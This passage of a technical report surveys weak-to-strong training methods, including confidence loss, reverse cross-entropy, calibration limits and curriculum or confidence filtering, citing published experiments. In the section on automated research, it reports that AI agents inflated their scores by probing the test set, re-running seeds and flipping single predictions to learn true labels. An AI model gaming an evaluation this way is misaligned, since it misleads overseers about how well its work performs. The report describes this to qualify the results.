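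Both depend on which items the student treats as similar. Suppose there are ten versions of one exam answer, all correct, and the supervisor marks nine of them "correct" and one "incorrect". If the student must give all ten nearly the same prediction, its best choice is a probability of about 0.9 for "correct". Fitting the one mistake would raise its loss on the other nine, so its top answer is "correct" for all ten, including the one the supervisor got wrong. It will also give about 0.9 to an eleventh version that nobody labelled.

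The same reasoning explains when correction fails. If the supervisor wrongly marks all ten versions "incorrect", the student has no similar examples with the right label from which to correct the mistake. The chemist's misconception caused the same problem, except that the labels there came from many voters instead of one model.

### The confidence loss

The most successful method in the 2023 experiments encourages the student to trust its own answers. The researchers replace the supervisor's label with a mixture:

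target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α controls how much this prediction counts.

Suppose the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction hardens to 0. For the largest students, α was 0.75, so the target is

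0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15

Ordinary training would have raised the student's prediction towards 0.6, but the confidence loss lowers it towards 0.15. If α were 0.5, the weight used for the smaller students, the target would be 0.3 and the student's prediction would not change.

At a weight of 0.75, even a completely certain supervisor could move the target only to 0.25, so the target for any single item would always favor the student's existing answer. The researchers therefore start with α at 0 and raise it gradually over the first fifth of training, which gives the student some time to learn the task from the weak labels.

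They also set the threshold so that half of each batch fell above it, instead of fixing it at 0.5, because their datasets contained equal numbers of each answer. If most predictions in the batch were below 0.3, the student's 0.3 would harden to 1 and the target would become 0.9. This stops a student from drifting towards the same answer for everything, but it requires a good estimate of how common each answer is.

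With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and stopping training at exactly the right time helped less. But for smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. When the supervisor's verdict was written in the prompt, the confidence loss raised the average PGR only to 4.6%, with a large margin of error.

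EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the experiment with openly available models. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to be informative. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the group considered this weak evidence. A test of the average improvement gave p = 0.135, and one based on ranking the differences by size gave p = 0.079.

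Sixteen wins out of 21 would be unusual by chance if you counted only wins (p = 0.013). The ranking test gives a weaker result because the confidence loss usually helped a little, but the five times it hurt, the effect tended to be larger.

This is consistent with the jump to 80%, because the gap between the models was much smaller here, and EleutherAI estimated that the original experiments also showed little effect at these sizes. The group also tried two rounds of relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels, but this didn't reliably help either.

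### Using confidence as a weight

Another way to reduce imitation is to replace the ordinary, or *forward*, cross-entropy with *reverse* cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, where p is still the supervisor's label and q the student's prediction. With two possible answers, we can rewrite it as

reverse cross-entropy = −log(1 − p) − q × log(p / (1 − p))

The last factor is the *log-odds* of the label. It is positive when the supervisor favours "correct" and negative when it favours "incorrect". The student controls only q, so it gets the lowest loss by moving q all the way to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second. Differentiating with respect to the gap between the student's two scores gives the push on that gap:

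push towards "correct" = q(1 − q) × log(p / (1 − p))

| Supervisor's label for "correct" | Best prediction, forward | Best prediction, reverse | Strength of push (size of log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 2.94 |

Reverse cross-entropy thus pushes the model towards full certainty in a soft label's top answer, and the label's confidence sets the weight of that push. A label of 0.95 gets almost 15 times the weight of a label of 0.55. A hard label would get infinite weight, so this loss needs soft labels or a limit on how extreme labels can be.

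The weights matter most when the student can't tell items apart. Suppose it sees three such items, and the supervisor gives "correct" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01. The average is 0.54, so a student trained with forward cross-entropy narrowly favours "correct". The log-odds are 1.39, 1.39 and −4.60, which sum to −1.82, so reverse cross-entropy pushes the student to "incorrect". Giving extreme labels more weight is useful if the supervisor's confidence in them is justified, but it also lets one badly overconfident label outweigh two sensible ones.

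*Reverse KL divergence* has a milder effect because it subtracts the student's entropy from reverse cross-entropy, which removes the push towards full certainty. The best prediction for a single item is again the supervisor's label. For the three items together, the student averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities and predicts 0.35.

#### What the experiments found

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, compared forward and reverse losses on two datasets of chatbot responses, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. They used small, older models from the GPT-2 family as both supervisors and students. Reverse KL divergence gave higher accuracy than forward KL divergence in all 12 combinations, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat forward cross-entropy in ten.

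They also tested three pairs of larger models on the harmlessness data. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Supervisor and student (parameters) | Forward cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 7 billion | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| 3 billion, 14 billion | 95.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| 7 billion, 14 billion | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.5% |

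Forward KL divergence and forward cross-entropy differ only by the entropy of the supervisor's labels, so they should train identical students. Their results differed by up to 0.3 percentage points, which gives a rough measure of the noise. Reverse KL divergence beat its forward version by at most 0.2 points. The gains from reverse cross-entropy, 0.2 to 0.7 points, are a little more convincing but still small.

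The gains were larger when Yao and colleagues corrupted the labels by swapping the supervisor's probabilities for the two responses on some items. With 30% of the labels swapped, a GPT-2 student reached 81.6% accuracy with forward cross-entropy and 89.5% with reverse cross-entropy. With half swapped, no method worked reliably, and accuracy ranged from 27% to 60%. The researchers ran each of these tests only once, and they warn that reverse KL divergence can become overconfident when the labels are extremely noisy.

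They argue for reverse KL divergence on the grounds that a weak supervisor's low probabilities are unreliable, so the student should concentrate on the answers the supervisor strongly favours. This argument makes most sense when there are many possible answers, but each question in both datasets has only two, so these experiments don't test how well the method ignores bad information about the less likely answers.

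They also prove that a student trained with reverse KL divergence beats its supervisor by at least the size of the disagreement between them. The proof assumes that training adjusts only the final layer, that the possible students form a convex set, and that one of those students is exactly right. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that convexity usually fails for classifiers that use softmax. Their version removes these assumptions but adds an error term that may cancel the gain.

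#### When the supervisor is barely sure

Xu and colleagues also prove that moving every label closer to 0.5 doesn't change the best student under reverse cross-entropy. If a label of 0.9 becomes 0.5004, the supervisor's top answer is the same, so the student's best prediction is still 1. With forward cross-entropy, the best prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.5004, so a tiny training error can change the student's answer.

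In their experiments, accuracy with forward cross-entropy fell quickly as the labels approached 0.5, while reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even at changes as extreme as this one. However, the test made every label less confident in the same way, so it doesn't show what happens when the supervisor has good reason to be unsure and a label of 0.5004 really means it has almost no idea.

With unaltered weak labels, reverse cross-entropy beat forward cross-entropy in all six pairs of models on the helpfulness data, where accuracy was only 66% to 70%, but in just one of the six on the harmlessness data, where accuracy was above 90%. All three pairs of larger Qwen models did worse with the reverse loss on the harmlessness data, whereas Yao and colleagues had found gains for three pairs of newer Qwen models on the same kind of data. The confidence loss from Burns and colleagues beat forward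 cross-entropy in the same seven pairs as the reverse loss. These results make sense if pushing the student towards certainty helps mainly when the supervisor is often unsure.

Xu and colleagues therefore used reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and forward cross-entropy for the rest. This beat forward cross-entropy alone in all 12 pairs. The median gain was about 0.2 percentage points, and the largest was 3.2. The method has an extra setting, the share of labels that count as unconfident, so some of the improvement could come from tuning it.

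### What happens to calibration

These methods are mostly judged by accuracy, but making a student more certain also affects its calibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far a student's calibration can differ from its supervisor's. For two possible answers, their result means that the expected calibration errors differ by at most

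√(1 − exp(−d))

where d is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions. If d is 0.001, the difference is at most 0.03. A supervisor with a calibration error of 0.2 would then produce a student with an error of at least 0.17, so close imitation passes on bad calibration as well as good.

The limit quickly becomes loose as d grows. If d is 0.1, the two errors can differ by up to 0.31. Suppose a calibrated supervisor assigns "correct" a probability of 0.7 for every item in a set, and a reverse loss pushes the student's probability to 0.99. Then d is 0.78, and the theorem allows a calibration error as high as 0.74. The actual error would be 0.29, because the student would still be right 70% of the time. If the student could tell right answers from wrong ones better than its supervisor, some of the extra confidence might be justified.

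In experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor became more capable, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were usually well calibrated, which helps explain why such labels can be useful despite many errors. But anyone using the student's probabilities, for example to decide which answers to recheck, would need to measure the student's calibration separately.

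### If weak labels never run out

A weak model can label any number of items, which makes it harder to keep the student from imitating it. The student's labels have two possible explanations: they show the right answer, or they show whatever the supervisor would say. Even if the first explanation starts out a million times more likely, each supervisor error that the second predicts is evidence for the second, and enough errors can outweigh the initial odds.

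If each such error doubles the odds in favour of the second explanation, the two are equally likely after 20 errors. Softening each update, so that an error multiplies the odds by only 1.07, delays this point to about 200 errors but doesn't prevent it. Soft labels change the target rather than how strongly each item counts, but they don't solve the problem either, because a student with unlimited data learns to imitate the supervisor's probabilities.

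One proposal would limit the total influence of all the weak labels. Suppose the first error doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on. Any number of errors together then multiplies the odds by at most 4, so the first explanation stays at least 250,000 times more likely than the second.

The limit also reduces the influence of the labels the supervisor got right. Someone has to decide in advance how much the supervisor's labels should count as evidence, and a low limit may leave the student with too little evidence to identify the task. The proposal is also only a sketch. In this example, influence is a factor that multiplies the odds of each explanation, but a neural network doesn't keep a list of explanations with odds attached. A smaller learning rate reduces the effect of each label in a loosely similar way, but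 there is not yet a formal definition of influence or a proof that limiting it would prevent imitation in a network.

### Automated search for better methods

By 2026, AI agents were designing weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. A 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled pairs of chatbot responses, and the agents looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

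Several of their methods changed the soft labels before training. One, with a PGR of 0.78, combined the supervisor's verdict with the student's estimate from before fine-tuning. Suppose the student's estimate gives response A a 30% chance of being better, and the supervisor prefers A. If the supervisor prefers A in 80% of cases where A is better and 40% of cases where it is worse, its verdict doubles the odds that A is better, and the new soft label is 0.46. If it prefers A 60% of the time either way, its verdict is uninformative and the label stays at 0.3.

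The agents' method estimated these error rates separately for each item, from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student gave the same answer to differently worded prompts. It then trained the student, used the student's new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeated the process. Estimating a rate for each item avoids one weakness of the noise correction by Natarajan and colleagues, which uses a single error rate for a whole class. But the method works only if the student's initial predictions are informative.

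Another method, with a PGR of 0.62, softened some of the labels. It measured how much the loss on each item fell during a trial run and treated items whose loss fell little as probably noisy. It kept the labels of the 60% of items whose loss fell most and moved the rest towards 0.5, moving them further the less their loss had fallen.

A method with a PGR of 0.93 relied less on the supervisor. After a first round of training on weak labels, it adjusted the student to be confident and consistent when the two responses swapped places. If the student gave response A a probability of 0.9 when A came first, it should also give A about 0.9 when A came second. The second stage used no labels, so the high PGR isn't evidence for any particular type of label.

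The scores may overstate how well the methods work, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Wen and colleagues say this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others changed one prediction at a time to find out the true labels. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best method worked on both maths and coding, but the other worked only on maths.

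They also tried combining the two models' opinions in an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. The larger model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers tried only one simple way of asking for them. A method that recovers most of the gap between two small models may therefore do little in a real system.

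### Combining and choosing supervisors

Averaging the predictions of several weak models can remove some of their individual errors. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same weak model on separate parts of a dataset of product reviews and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. Students trained on the combined labels consistently had a lower loss than those trained on one supervisor's labels, mostly because of lower variance. As with human votes, averaging can't remove a mistake that all the supervisors share.

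Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that accuracy can be a misleading guide to which supervisors to include, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 0.10, of which the student can represent 0.09, and supervisor B has a squared error of 0.20, of which the student can represent only 0.02. If the student would have an error of 0.05 even with true labels, its total error is 0.14 after training on A's labels and 0.07 after training on B's, so B is the better supervisor despite being less accurate.

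Burns and colleagues saw the same effect with random and systematic errors, but Li and Cai calculate it exactly for squared loss and students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. They show that choosing supervisors by the size and overlap of their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice, relative to the error that a better choice could remove.

Comparing two supervisors' predictions on unlabelled data can't always show how much weight each should get. Li and Cai construct two situations that have different true answers, but each supervisor makes identical predictions in both. The student learns best with 62.5% of the weight on the first supervisor in one situation, and with 62.5% on the second supervisor in the other.

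A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose among m supervisors, because the choice requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student's internal representation is. This result covers cases such as training a final linear layer on a frozen network, but not fine-tuning a whole language model, where mixing two supervisors' labels may produce a student that isn't a mixture of the students trained on each supervisor's labels separately.

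## Experiments that select or order examples by how peaked their labels are

Researchers can also use a supervisor's confidence to choose which examples a student trains on, and in what order. *Curriculum learning* means training on easy examples before harder ones, which requires a score for how difficult each example is. Soft labels might provide that score without a separate measure of difficulty. If the supervisor is more confident about easier examples, sorting them from the most peaked label to the flattest orders them from easy to hard.

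When there are two possible answers, sorting by entropy gives the same order as sorting by the probability of the top answer. With more answers, the two orders can differ. A label of 70/15/15 has a more probable top answer than a label of 60/40/0, but it counts as harder by entropy because its entropy is 0.82 nats and the other's is 0.67.

The sorting is useful only if the supervisor is right more often when it is surer, the items it finds easy are also easy for the student, and students learn better when easy items come first. The evidence is weakest for the last condition.

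### Is a peaked label a sign of an easy item?

Sorting examples by how peaked their labels are doesn't strictly require a calibrated supervisor. A supervisor that is right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.99, and 60% of the time when it assigns 0.9, is badly overconfident, but its labels still put the examples in a sensible order. A supervisor that assigns 0.7 to every example can't order them, even if it is calibrated. Labels made from a few votes give only a rough order.

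Some evidence suggests that people and models find the same items hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) scored exam and trivia questions on six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. On every measure, Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, was less accurate on harder questions. But the measures correlated only weakly with each other, so a question could be hard on one and easy on another.

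Burns and colleagues compared a weak model's confidence with human difficulty ratings and with GPT-4's judgments of which of two questions was easier. The three measures agreed more on reasoning tasks, such as competition maths, than on some language tasks, where they agreed little. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may have made some of them easier for small models.

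Ordering examples by peakedness also mixes up difficult examples with ones where people's tastes differ. If people are evenly split over whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, the soft label is 0.5, which is easy to learn because an untrained student may already predict about 0.5. The top-answer label for the same item is hard to learn because a slightly different group of voters could have reversed it. An example's difficulty therefore depends partly on the type of label.

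### Soft labels already weight the examples

Even when examples aren't sorted, a new student at first learns more from confident soft labels than from uncertain ones, because the gradient on a score is the prediction minus the label. The table shows the push on the score for "correct" at three points in training.

| Label for "correct" | Student predicts 0.5 | Student predicts 0.7 | Student predicts 0.9 |
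|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, 0.95 | up 0.45 | up 0.25 | up 0.05 |
| Soft, 0.7 | up 0.20 | none | down 0.20 |
| Soft, 0.55 | up 0.05 | down 0.15 | down 0.35 |
| Top-answer, from any of these | up 0.50 | up 0.30 | up 0.10 |

For a student that starts with a probability of 0.5, the most peaked label counts nine times as much as the flattest, while labels that keep only the top answer all count the same.

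This is a form of weighting, not a curriculum, because the student still sees every example on every pass. It also doesn't make the student finish learning the confident examples first. If the student can adjust each prediction separately and starts at 0.5, it needs about six times as many small steps to get within 0.01 of a confident label of 0.95 as to get within 0.01 of a flat label of 0.55, because the confident label is farther from 0.5.

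The weighting weakens as predictions approach their labels, and it can reverse. A student that already predicts 0.9 for all three items gets its largest update from the flattest label, which lowers its prediction. This matters for pretrained models, which often favor one answer before fine-tuning starts. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues built each student's output layer from the weights the model already used to produce "0" and "1", so its first predictions could be far from 0.5.

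### Does an easy-first order help?

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test when ordering examples by difficulty helps. They scored each photo by how reliably models predicted its label after training on other photos. They then started with a small training set and added photos in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or random order. The random order was a control, since any benefit it had must have come from the growing dataset.

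They tried 180 growth schedules for each order. The best of 180 schedules will usually beat an average run by luck, so they also trained 540 networks in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as a baseline. On two standard photo datasets, easy-first, hard-first and random orders all performed about equally well, and none beat that baseline by a statistically significant amount.

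One possible reason is that networks already follow an implicit curriculum. Wu and colleagues found that networks of similar design learn photos in much the same order even when trained on them in random order.

#### Short training

Easy-first training did help when training was cut from 50 passes through the data to five or one, most of all with one, but hard-first training didn't. With only as many training steps as one pass takes, the random order with a growing dataset also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from concentrating on fewer photos.

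Fine-tuning a language model is often this short. Burns and colleagues used two passes over the data for language tasks and one for reward modelling. But the benefit may not carry over to fine-tuning, because their students had already learned much from pretraining, while these image networks were trained from scratch.

#### Noisy labels

Easy-first training also helped a lot when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels, but not because of the order. With 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never used the hardest photos, which effectively discarded the wrong labels. The researchers had tried starting with 80% or 40% of the data, which matched the share of unscrambled labels in those two cases. They hadn't tried 60%, so no schedule could do the same at 40% noise.

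This worked because the scrambled labels were random. If a photo of a truck has the label "frog", models trained on other photos will predict "truck", and the mismatch makes the photo look hard. Easy-first training also performed best on a larger collection of food photos with noisy labels, though that result comes from only one run per schedule.

Simplified models of learning give similar results. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) defines an example as hard if its irrelevant features vary a lot. In one case it analyzes, starting with easy examples speeds up learning considerably but improves the final result only modestly. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) finds that a curriculum helps only when the noise is moderate.

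### Ordering by human disagreement

Wu and colleagues got their difficulty scores from models. Two other groups used disagreement between people, which is closer to sorting examples by how peaked their soft labels are.

*Curriculum Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition from Crowdsourced Labels* (Lotfian and Busso, 2018) trained networks to recognise emotions in podcast clips, each rated by at least five people. It sorted about 11,750 training clips into five bins by difficulty, trained on the easiest bin, then added the others one at a time.

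The study compared three measures of difficulty: the errors of a model trained earlier, the disagreement between raters, and a version of the disagreement measure that also estimates each rater's reliability. The table shows averages over ten runs. For arousal (how calm or active a speaker sounds) and valence (how negative or positive), a score of 1 means perfect agreement with the average human rating.

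| Training | Arousal | Valence | Five emotions (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 0.719 | 0.293 | 39.7% |
| Random bins | 0.721 | 0.290 | 39.6% |
| Errors of an earlier model | 0.723 | 0.298 | 40.8% |
| Disagreement between raters | 0.728 | 0.304 | 41.4% |
| Disagreement, adjusted for rater reliability | 0.735 | 0.313 | 42.1% |

Ordering examples by human disagreement worked better than ordering them by a model's errors, and accounting for unreliable raters improved the results further. The random bins are the fairest comparison because the networks with a curriculum trained for 250 iterations, while those without one trained for only 100.

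However, the experiment changed how much weight each clip got as well as the order. The learning rate fell from 0.001 for the first bin to 0.00001 when the last one joined, and the network used the easiest clips in all five stages but the hardest only in the last. Adding up the learning rates over the stages gives an easy clip about 166 times the weight of a hard one. Lotfian and Busso did this deliberately, to give difficult clips less influence. The comparison with random bins shows that it matters which clips get the most weight, but it doesn't show whether those clips have to come first. For the five emotions, adding the hardest bin brought no further improvement under the best measure.

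#### Curricula that don't run from easy to hard

Elgaar and Amiri (2023), in *HuCurl*, made the weighting explicit. They divided texts into groups by the entropy of their human votes, then multiplied the loss on each group by

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − s)))

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The setting r controls how fast the weight changes, and s is the moment at which it reaches one half. With r = 10 and s = 0.5, a group starts with a weight of 0.007 and ends with 0.993, so it gradually joins the training. A negative r makes a group fade out instead.

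They compared a fixed easy-to-hard schedule with schedules found by an automated search, which chose r and s for each group. The table shows accuracy for models trained on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, and for models trained on the ChaosNLI items, along with the average over seven training sets. The researchers tested the ChaosNLI models on ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Schedule | SNLI | ChaosNLI | Average of seven |
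|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 87.9% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Easy to hard, by human entropy | 88.0% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Easy to hard, by model loss | 87.9% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Found by search, by human entropy | 88.3% | 78.3% | 78.4% |

Sorting examples by the entropy of their human labels helped a little on average, but sorting them by a model's loss didn't. Most of the gain was on smaller datasets. On the full SNLI data, the best schedule added 0.4 percentage points.

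The best schedules rarely ran from easy to hard. The weight on hard examples tended to fall during training, whereas an easy-to-hard curriculum would have raised it. On Reddit posts, some of the best schedules gave easy examples less weight early in training. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that a fixed order, whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy, may do worse than a schedule chosen for the task.

The search covered at least 100 settings per dataset, while ordinary training had no comparable tuning, so some of the advantage may come from the extra tuning. But the schedules also transferred between models, so they did not just happen to suit one network. A schedule found with an 82-million-parameter model raised the accuracy of a 125-million-parameter model trained on ChaosNLI from 76.2% to 78.4%.

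For a new student, soft labels have roughly the same effect as giving disputed examples less weight. Neither Lotfian and Busso nor Elgaar and Amiri compared their curricula with training on the vote shares, which needs no schedule. Their gains might therefore shrink or disappear if the student were already learning from soft labels.

### Keeping only the most confident labels

If the benefit comes from giving doubtful labels less weight, the simplest approach is to leave them out. Burns and colleagues tried this, training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the weak supervisor was most confident. It helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but no longer helped once they were 70% to 80% accurate. They saw this on both language tasks and chess puzzles, although they hadn't tuned the method carefully.

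Keeping only the most confident labels can discard more useful information when the supervisor is more accurate. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 items with 60% accuracy, and only the 100 most confident labels, which are 90% accurate, are kept. The 900 discarded labels are then only 57% accurate, not much better than coin flips. If the supervisor is instead 80% accurate overall and 98% accurate on its top 100, the discarded labels are 78% accurate, and a student could have learned a lot from them.

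#### Filtering out the hard questions

Confidence filtering also changes which questions remain. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each maths problem ten times, and measured its confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Stricter thresholds made the remaining labels more accurate. But on competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the average grade fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 with the strictest one, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

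Some filtering was still much better than none. With Llama 3 8B as the supervisor and Llama 3 70B as the student, the student's accuracy on school-level problems rose from 75.2% without a filter to 80.3% with a threshold of 70%. The supervisor scored 74.8%, so the student trained without a filter was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor.

Filtering too strictly lowered the student's accuracy. The effect was clearest in a test of another pair of models on about 5,000 competition problems, where accuracy fell from 20.0% to 16.8% when the threshold rose from 30% to 50%. The stricter filter also left fewer problems to train on, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of quantity. Shi and colleagues argue that filtering makes it easier to correct the supervisor's errors but weakens coverage expansion, the student's ability to answer items its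 supervisor couldn't label.

To bring the discarded problems back with better labels, the researchers trained the student on the confident labels and then had it answer the discarded problems. They kept the answers it was confident about and trained a fresh copy of the student on those answers and the original confident labels. The table gives accuracy on the school-level problems.

| Threshold in the first round | Confident labels only | With relabelled problems, filtered | With relabelled problems, unfiltered |
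|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 80.7% | 79.6% |

The test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. No single gain in the table is convincing, but the filtered version scored higher at all four thresholds. These results aren't evidence for training on easy examples first, because the final student trained on both sets together. The researchers used the confident labels first only because they needed them to produce better labels for the rest.

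### Training on easy examples alone

Confidence filtering tends to keep easy items, but some of their labels are still wrong. Researchers have trained students on easy examples with true labels to measure how much the lack of hard items alone reduces performance.

Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The models got better at puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, they did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

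They ran a similar test on language tasks, where they defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. They kept the number of training examples the same at each difficulty level. Including harder examples generally improved accuracy, until the examples became too hard for the student to fit. Large students often did well when trained on easy examples alone.

Hase and colleagues got more encouraging results. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a student gets from easy data:

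supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three scores are accuracies on hard test questions. If a model gets 50% right without training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones, training on easy examples recovers 80% of the gap. This resembles PGR, but the baseline is the student's accuracy before training rather than a weak supervisor's.

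Llama-2-70b recovered 70% to 100% of the gap with eight or ten easy examples in its prompt. The share fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions would be mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Under that assumption, training on easy questions worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Easy questions were also usually better for a fixed budget if hard ones cost twice as much to label.

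The difference between chess and exam questions may come from what the student has already learned. Ten easy science questions can teach a model to give correct answers, and it may then apply what it learned in pretraining to harder ones. A difficult chess puzzle can require calculation that a model doesn't practise on easy puzzles. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that some test questions were in the models' pretraining data, which would inflate the results. They suggest that pretrained models may have less need for a carefully designed curriculum, since easy data alone already produces most of the improvement.

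### Selecting by what the student knows

Selection can also depend on how likely the student is to answer correctly, instead of on the supervisor's confidence. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a student to estimate this probability for each question. When the estimate was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak supervisor's soft label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

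The estimates seem sensible in the paper's examples. The student estimated a 99.6% chance that it could judge the answer "cancer" to a question about which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. It estimated only a 12.7% chance for "respiratory sacs" as the name for the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles.

The table gives accuracy on three language tasks, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student.

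| Training | Science questions | Yes-or-no questions | Commonsense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Selective training | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training performed best on all three tasks, but most of the gap remained on two of them. It needed true labels from other datasets to identify which questions the student could answer correctly. The other methods didn't use these labels, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, though in practice people can often provide true answers to easier questions.

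This method nearly reverses confidence filtering. It replaces the supervisor's labels on questions the student can answer and keeps them on questions that are hard for the student. If the supervisor also does poorly on those hard questions, the labels that remain are probably its least accurate. They can still be worth using, because the student has no better labels for those questions.

### Preference pairs

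Sorting preference labels raises a further problem, because a pair's difficulty depends on both responses. Suppose a prompt asks for a difficult proof. Response A is correct, B has a subtle error and C is gibberish. Nearly everyone will prefer A to C, so the label for A over C might be 0.98, even though few people could write the proof. The label for A over B might be 0.6.

One prompt can therefore supply both an easy pair and a hard one, so a developer could put the easy pairs first without changing the mix of topics. This would avoid the loss of whole subjects that Shi and colleagues found in maths.

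Discarding the flat labels is riskier. A student that only compares good proofs with gibberish can get every pair right by checking whether the response looks like a proof. The pair that would teach it to look for errors may have a label of 0.6 and be discarded. But many flat labels only reflect differences in taste, and peakedness alone isn't enough to tell them apart from the useful ones. Burns and colleagues tried a confidence filter on language tasks and chess but didn't report results for it on preferences, so their work doesn't settle whether discarding flat preference labels helps.

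### When the confident errors come first

Any method that relies on peaked labels will do badly if the supervisor confidently makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 exam answers include 50 that are incorrect because of the same subtle flaw. The chemist misses the flaw in 20 and gives "correct" a probability of 0.95. She suspects a problem in the other 30 and gives "correct" only 0.3.

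She can still be perfectly calibrated. If she is 95% sure of each of 400 answers and gets 380 right, these 20 are all her mistakes at that level.

If a student trains first on her 400 most peaked labels, it sees 20 flawed answers, all labeled "correct". It sees the other 30 flawed answers, which have hesitant labels, only later. The table shows what the student predicts for a flawed answer, assuming it can't tell the 50 apart.

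| Training data | Soft labels | Top-answer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 400 most peaked labels | 0.95 | Close to 1 |
| All 1,000 labels, until predictions settle | 0.56 | 0.40 |

With enough training on all the labels, the order stops mattering. If training is short, the early mistakes may not have time to fade, but Wu and colleagues found that easy-first orders helped in short training. If a filter permanently removes the flat labels, the student never trains on the evidence against the mistake.

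Soft labels do slightly worse than top-answer labels here, even on the full data. The 20 confident mistakes outweigh the 30 hesitant but right labels, so the student still favours the wrong answer, "correct". With top-answer labels, each example counts equally, so the 30 right labels outweigh the 20 mistakes.

Relabelling could make the problem worse. A student that has learned to predict 0.95 for flawed answers would label the other 30 "correct" with enough confidence to pass the filter, making all 50 labels wrong. This error may be less common in maths, where ten wrong solutions often end in different answers, so agreement between solutions is better evidence of correctness than a confident "yes" or "no".

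The difficulty score that Wu and colleagues used wouldn't catch these errors either. Models trained on the other confidently mislabelled answers would also predict "correct", so the wrong labels would look easy. Selecting examples by what the student has already learned could help, but only if it can already detect the flaw.
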